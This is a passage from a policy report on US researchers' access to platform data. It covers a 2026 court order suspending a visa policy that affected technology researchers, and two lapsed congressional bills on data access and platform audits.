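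On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while a lawsuit by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research continues. The government had argued that it was protecting Americans from coercion by foreign officials. Boasberg accepted that it may have a legitimate interest in excluding officials who censor Americans, but found that the policy also reached researchers and fact-checkers and probably violated the First Amendment by targeting one side of the debate. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the coalition, describes foreign researchers who had narrowed or stopped their work because they feared losing a visa. According to the institute, the parties have continued to argue over what the order covers.

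### American proposals for access

Congress has considered giving researchers a right to platform data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2021 and 2023, would have required large platforms to supply data for research proposals that the National Science Foundation had reviewed and approved. The bill would also have protected researchers and journalists from lawsuits over collecting public data, provided they respected users' privacy. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a 2022 House bill, was closer to the DSA because it combined data access with risk assessments and independent audits, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission.

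Both bills lapsed without becoming law. The Senate bill's protection from lawsuits would have helped researchers study LGBTQ speech through outside tests, which need no cooperation from the platform. The House bill would have made companies examine their own systems even if no researcher applied. Either would probably have faced a First Amendment challenge. A duty to share existing records with researchers should be easier to defend than California's reporting law, which imposed the state's own categories.
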